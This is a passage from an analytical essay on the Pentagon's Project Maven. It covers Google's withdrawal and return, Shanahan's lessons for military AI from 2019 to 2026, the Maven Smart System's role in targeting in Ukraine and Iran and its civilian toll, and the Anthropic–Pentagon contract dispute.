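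Walker answered that Google had been right to "press the reset button" until it had its own principles and review process, but that the decision concerned "a discrete contract", not defense work in general. He was frustrated that people doubted the company's commitment to national security. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) reported that Google was already working with Shanahan's new office on cybersecurity, health care and business automation. Both men therefore had a partnership to protect, which may explain some of the warmth.

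The leaked emails support Shanahan on the secrecy and show that it was a term of the deal. Black had given much the same advice two years before Shanahan drew the lesson. But Shanahan's diagnosis explains the rumors better than it explains the protest. The employees who wrote to Pichai described the software fairly accurately, and they had heard Greene's assurances and found them insufficient. More openness in 2017 might have spared Google the embarrassment of a leak and would have let engineers decide beforehand whether to take part, but it would not have persuaded people who thought Google should stay out of "the business of war".

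### Was Maven a weapons project?

On the same stage, Shanahan denied that Maven was "a weapons project". The denial was literally correct for the software of 2017 and 2018, which drew boxes around objects in video. It did not fly the drone or release a weapon, and a person decided what each box meant and what to do about it. Cukor had said in July 2017 that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon". More than half of the detections were wrong, so it would have been reckless to use them without a person's judgment.

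Shanahan's statements from 2017 make the denial harder to accept as a description of the project's purpose. He named targeting as a possible use in May, and again in November when he spoke to OTH about map coordinates. In the November interview he also said that after drone video he meant to move on to "document exploitation, targeting, and some other things". He hoped the Pentagon would never again produce a weapons system without AI in it.

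Cukor's best-known remark was that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". This is weaker evidence of a link between Maven and weapons than it seems, because the American military uses "weapon system" for an aircraft with its sensors and support equipment as well as for the bomb it drops. He could have been describing a surveillance drone. Still, the phrase was odd, given that the project's leaders later insisted it had nothing to do with weapons.

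The employees' argument was about what the military could do with the technology later, so it did not depend on Maven already being a weapon. Greene's assurances covered only what the software did at the time. The employees turned out to be right about its later use. In 2020 an Army corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting, and Gen. Chris Donahue, who later commanded that corps, said yes when Manson asked him whether Maven was a weapons system. He was speaking of a much more capable product than the one Google had worked on, and Kraus does not report whether any detection by Google's algorithms led to a strike.

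Maven's supporters reply that better detection can also spare civilians. One team member blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven. He argued that without the delay, AI on the drone's camera feed would have saved them. His claim is hard to believe without evidence that the algorithms of the time would have recognized the people on the ground as civilians, which is quite different from detecting that they were there. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always say such technology will save lives but "don't really specify how".

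### Google's return

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Its blog post about the revision did not mention the removal, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office.

In spring 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged Pichai to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", terms that the AI company Anthropic had refused. The agreement says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

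About a thousand employees had signed the protest letter by early May, compared with more than 4,600 in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power. She added that after Maven the company had shut down many of its internal mailing lists, where employees had first learned of the 2017 contract.

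## The lessons Shanahan drew and how they have fared, 2019 to 2026

Shanahan had directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for a little over two months when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019. The center's job was to spread AI throughout the Defense Department, and he told the senators that Maven had directly informed its approach. He has repeatedly discussed Maven's lessons since he retired in 2020. By 2026, when the Maven Smart System was helping American forces find and strike targets in Iran, he was worried that the Pentagon was neglecting some of those lessons.

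### Start with a real project

In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), Shanahan said Maven had taught the department that there was "no substitute for simply embarking on an AI project". He also wanted more systematic AI training at every level to supplement hands-on experience.

The center could build on Maven's first data, tools and infrastructure, and on its templates for contracts, testing and security. Its staff were already reusing Maven's tools to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes. The center chose the H-60 helicopter for its first maintenance project, partly because there was enough data to train algorithms. That had also been an argument for starting Maven with drone video.

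The Maven Smart System is fairly good evidence for this lesson. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) quotes an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises that found about 20 people using the software could match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, though, and "performance" could mean speed, accuracy or both. Allen, who had already praised Maven in 2017, co-wrote the CSIS paper.

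Shanahan's lesson is to start early with uses of AI where failure would do little harm. At a panel held around June 2026, transcribed as the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he said he would have preferred a period of "sandbox use" before the military put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, into anything related to combat. Around the end of 2019, he had similarly told West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in an interview that the department was trying AI in lower-risk work, such as intelligence collection, disaster relief and maintenance, before moving to higher-risk operations.

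### Data and infrastructure before algorithms

Maven's first team had found that it could buy good algorithms but lacked usable military data. In the West Point interview, Shanahan called data management a "perennial challenge" and said the department had to "liberate" its data. He said that with existing systems, the military had to work with the data it had, or "play the data as it lies", but that for future weapons it should manage data as carefully as cost, schedule and security. He also thought the department could adopt AI only as fast as it modernized its networks and computing.

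Cukor described the same problem in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS. Before Maven, he said, analysts spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. These are surely not measured figures, but they fit the Maven Smart System's main achievement, which was bringing data together. By 2024 Central Command's version showed data from 179 sources on one map.

Infrastructure is still a constraint. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges that September. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, so it has asked Congress to pay for government-owned ones. Maven faced a similar shortage in 2017.

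The best counterevidence comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had these models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain in speed, citing an anonymous official in Manson's book, so both reports probably rest on one source. If the figure is right, a better model mattered a great deal. But companies had already built the models, and the Pentagon's difficulty was getting them onto classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily".

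### Augment, accelerate, automate

Shanahan told the senators that Maven was meant to "augment, accelerate, and automate" the handling of intelligence from aircraft and other sensors. The order of the verbs suggests that software should help people first and take over parts of their work later, but he didn't present that order as a rule. He also promised that AI would "empower and augment, not replace" the people who serve.

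The Maven Smart System does all three. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, a strike goes through four steps.

1. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video, and a yellow box appears around each one.
2. A user selects a detection and can confirm or correct its label.
3. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, by time to strike, distance and fuel.
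4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. At the June panel, Shanahan replied "Right-click to kill" when the moderator compared the process to clicking through workplace training.

The first large test came in Ukraine. From May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps regularly sent Ukrainian forces "points of interest", which often gave the elevation, time and slightly imprecise location of a possible target. The euphemism was meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to Kraus, the corps sent 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on the busiest.

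The 267 work out at one every five and a half minutes around the clock. A team could review them properly at that rate, so the number alone is not a sign of careless checking. The officer's remark is more worrying. A person who accepts every detection is still in the process but no longer adds much to it, and there is then little difference between accelerating a decision and automating it.

The numbers in Iran were much larger. CSIS puts the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, at more than 1,000 targets struck with the system's help. Harper reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. On the June panel, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a thousand strikes a day leaves about seventy seconds for each decision if officers take them one after another. (Dividing the day evenly gives 86 seconds.) His estimate is too low for many first-day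 targets, because several teams can work at once and planners choose and vet "deliberate" targets beforehand. It applies better to "dynamic" targets, which appear during the fighting. Shanahan said a dynamic target can go from discovery to a commander's approval in less than ten minutes.

He was most concerned about pressure from above. He said that in every American war, commanders work through the prepared target list in about two weeks and then ask for more. If AI can always supply more, officers may start "rubber-stamping" them. He also questioned boasting about a thousand targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might be enough. A month earlier, in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, he had called the Iran operation "bereft of strategic thought" and said he felt bad for the people doing the targeting.

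In Maven's early days, Shanahan often said that AI would give analysts some time back, but by June 2026 he was less sure. He still wanted targeting staff to have more time for review, but added, "I'm not sure now, because the pressure has become so intense". The software did save time, but commanders seem to have used much of it for more strikes.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two farm laborers, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. By this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but did not help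 determine who was inside. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to Maven's supporters, though a rise in deaths after Maven's introduction would not by itself prove that Maven caused them.

The other was the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 160 civilians, according to *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026). Shanahan doubts that AI was the root cause. He thinks an old entry in a target database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and people failed to notice that a school had moved in. He admitted that he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. If he is right, the cause was outdated data, and software that compared the entry with public maps might have caught the error. But Feldstein's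 objection applies either way, because someone still needed the time and inclination to ask how old the information was.

### Be open with the public

After the break with Google, Shanahan said that transparency might be the biggest lesson he took from it. He was still talking about public trust in July 2025, on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025).

The Pentagon mostly became more secretive about Maven. Kraus writes that the program became exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests not long after the Google controversy, and that its budget is classified. Shanahan directed Maven until the end of 2018, so the exemption may have begun while he was in charge, but Kraus doesn't say exactly when it began or who decided on it.

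The program has become less secretive in some respects. CSIS notes that officials and companies now share more about the platform than ever, including video demonstrations, and that people who had long kept quiet talked to Manson. The 2027 budget request also gives a figure of $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

Most of this new material covers what the software can do, and very little covers how often it is wrong. Feldstein could cite a reported error rate of about 10 percent for Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, but had no figure for the Iran war. He called for a public accounting of how well the systems had performed. Shanahan strongly agreed and said the review must compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. He thinks people tend to hold machines to a stricter standard than each other, and that only data can settle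 what the standard should be. Maven had no baseline for human accuracy in 2017 either.

Publicity that is mainly boasting can also do harm. Shanahan, who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says they hear so much about American use of AI in Iran that they assume the United States will use it everywhere, even in nuclear command.

In November 2026 the Pentagon changed the name of the successor to Shanahan's center from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office, according to a department release carried by Newsroom America. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts then urged the office to share more with the public, as it had done under its old name.

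### Build ethics in from the start

In the West Point interview, Shanahan said the department would consider safe, lawful and ethical use from the first requirements through to operations, and would not use AI for a mission if it could not do so ethically. He listed five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means people can audit how a system was made and how it works, and "governable" means they can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

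Schmidt's Defense Innovation Board led the development of the principles, and Shanahan's center contributed. The secretary of defense approved them before Shanahan retired. In 2026, Shanahan said he was very proud of them.

They came almost three years after Maven was founded, and the project's early culture was a poor example of the lesson. Kraus recounts that one applicant, asked why he wanted to work there, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." The early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job. An influential member also liked to say that people who couldn't build AI talked about its ethics instead. He later said he had only meant that AI that worked badly frightened him more than unethical AI.

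That explanation is closer to Shanahan's position than it sounds, because when he talks about putting the principles into practice, he mostly talks about testing. On the June panel he singled out Jane Pinelis, who ran test and evaluation for Maven and then for his center. He was not convinced that anyone was independently evaluating frontier models before the military used them in combat, although the companies had recommended independent evaluation.

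Shanahan liked about 80 percent of the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026. He objected to its emphasis on speed regardless of the consequences, and thought the memo confused responsible AI with diversity programs. A line about using only models that provide "objective truth" angered him, because no frontier model can do that. He took it as a sign that the people in charge misunderstood the technology.

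### The five-year forecast

In February 2024 Shanahan predicted that it would take five years for the military to feel comfortable letting AI recommend the best weapon for a target or the best order of attack. He told Manson (2024), in *AI Targeting, Used in U.S. Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning*, that the algorithms would take time to develop and longer to trust. If the military used such a system "in an automated mode and something goes horribly wrong," he said, "people will not use it for a long time."

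His forecast, which pointed to early 2029, was too cautious, as the Maven Smart System was ranking candidate weapons for a strike by spring 2026. CSIS says that features still in development in 2024 were later in widespread use across every service. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used the language model Claude through the platform in the Iran war. It is harder to tell how far commanders relied on the recommendations, because the ranking appears in demonstrations and company documents, and officers can ignore it.

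Shanahan's warning about a disaster remains untested. The Minab strike went horribly wrong, and the number of people using the system kept rising. But he doesn't blame AI for the strike, and it was not the automated failure he had in mind.

### Maven in late 2026

In 2022 the Biden administration moved Maven out of the Pentagon's intelligence office and split it between two organizations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the computer vision, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the digital office take over all oversight of the platform and that the platform become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. In 2017 Work had told the team to add its algorithms to other people's programs of record.

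Mazol said the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as intelligence and targeting. Stanley told Harper's conference audience that the department was already "really good" at tactical uses, but not at connecting its supply chains well enough to sustain a war for months or years.

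Critics are less satisfied with the tactical uses. At a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Shanahan and the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it supplied the Maven Smart System's language features. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to change Anthropic's contract to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

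Shanahan sided with Anthropic the day before the deadline. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that people might expect him to back the Pentagon because of his history with Google. "Yet I'm sympathetic to Anthropic's position," he wrote. "More so than I was to Google's in 2018." He called the company's limits reasonable and said that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions* (Marcus) quotes him as writing that "No LLM, anywhere, in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it".

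The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but would not "let ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Michael came to see the restrictions as an irrational obstacle after a debate about AI in the planned Golden Dome missile defense, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He also said the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk.

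On paper the two sides wanted nearly the same thing, so the dispute was largely about who should set the limits. But the word "lawful" left a gap, because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not prohibit them, as Shanahan pointed out in June. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two senior reviews, one before design and one before fielding. A contract would have bound the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive.

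Shanahan objected to the models of early 2026 but did not call for a permanent ban. He objected most strongly to their use in fully autonomous weapons, but his remark about national security settings was broad enough to cover Claude's use in Maven, where a person still approved each strike. In June he specifically named target prioritization as a use that raised serious questions.

Anthropic refused to give way. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In March a federal judge halted the designation, called the Pentagon's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could "just stop using Claude". CSIS, however, described the company's results in court that spring as mixed.
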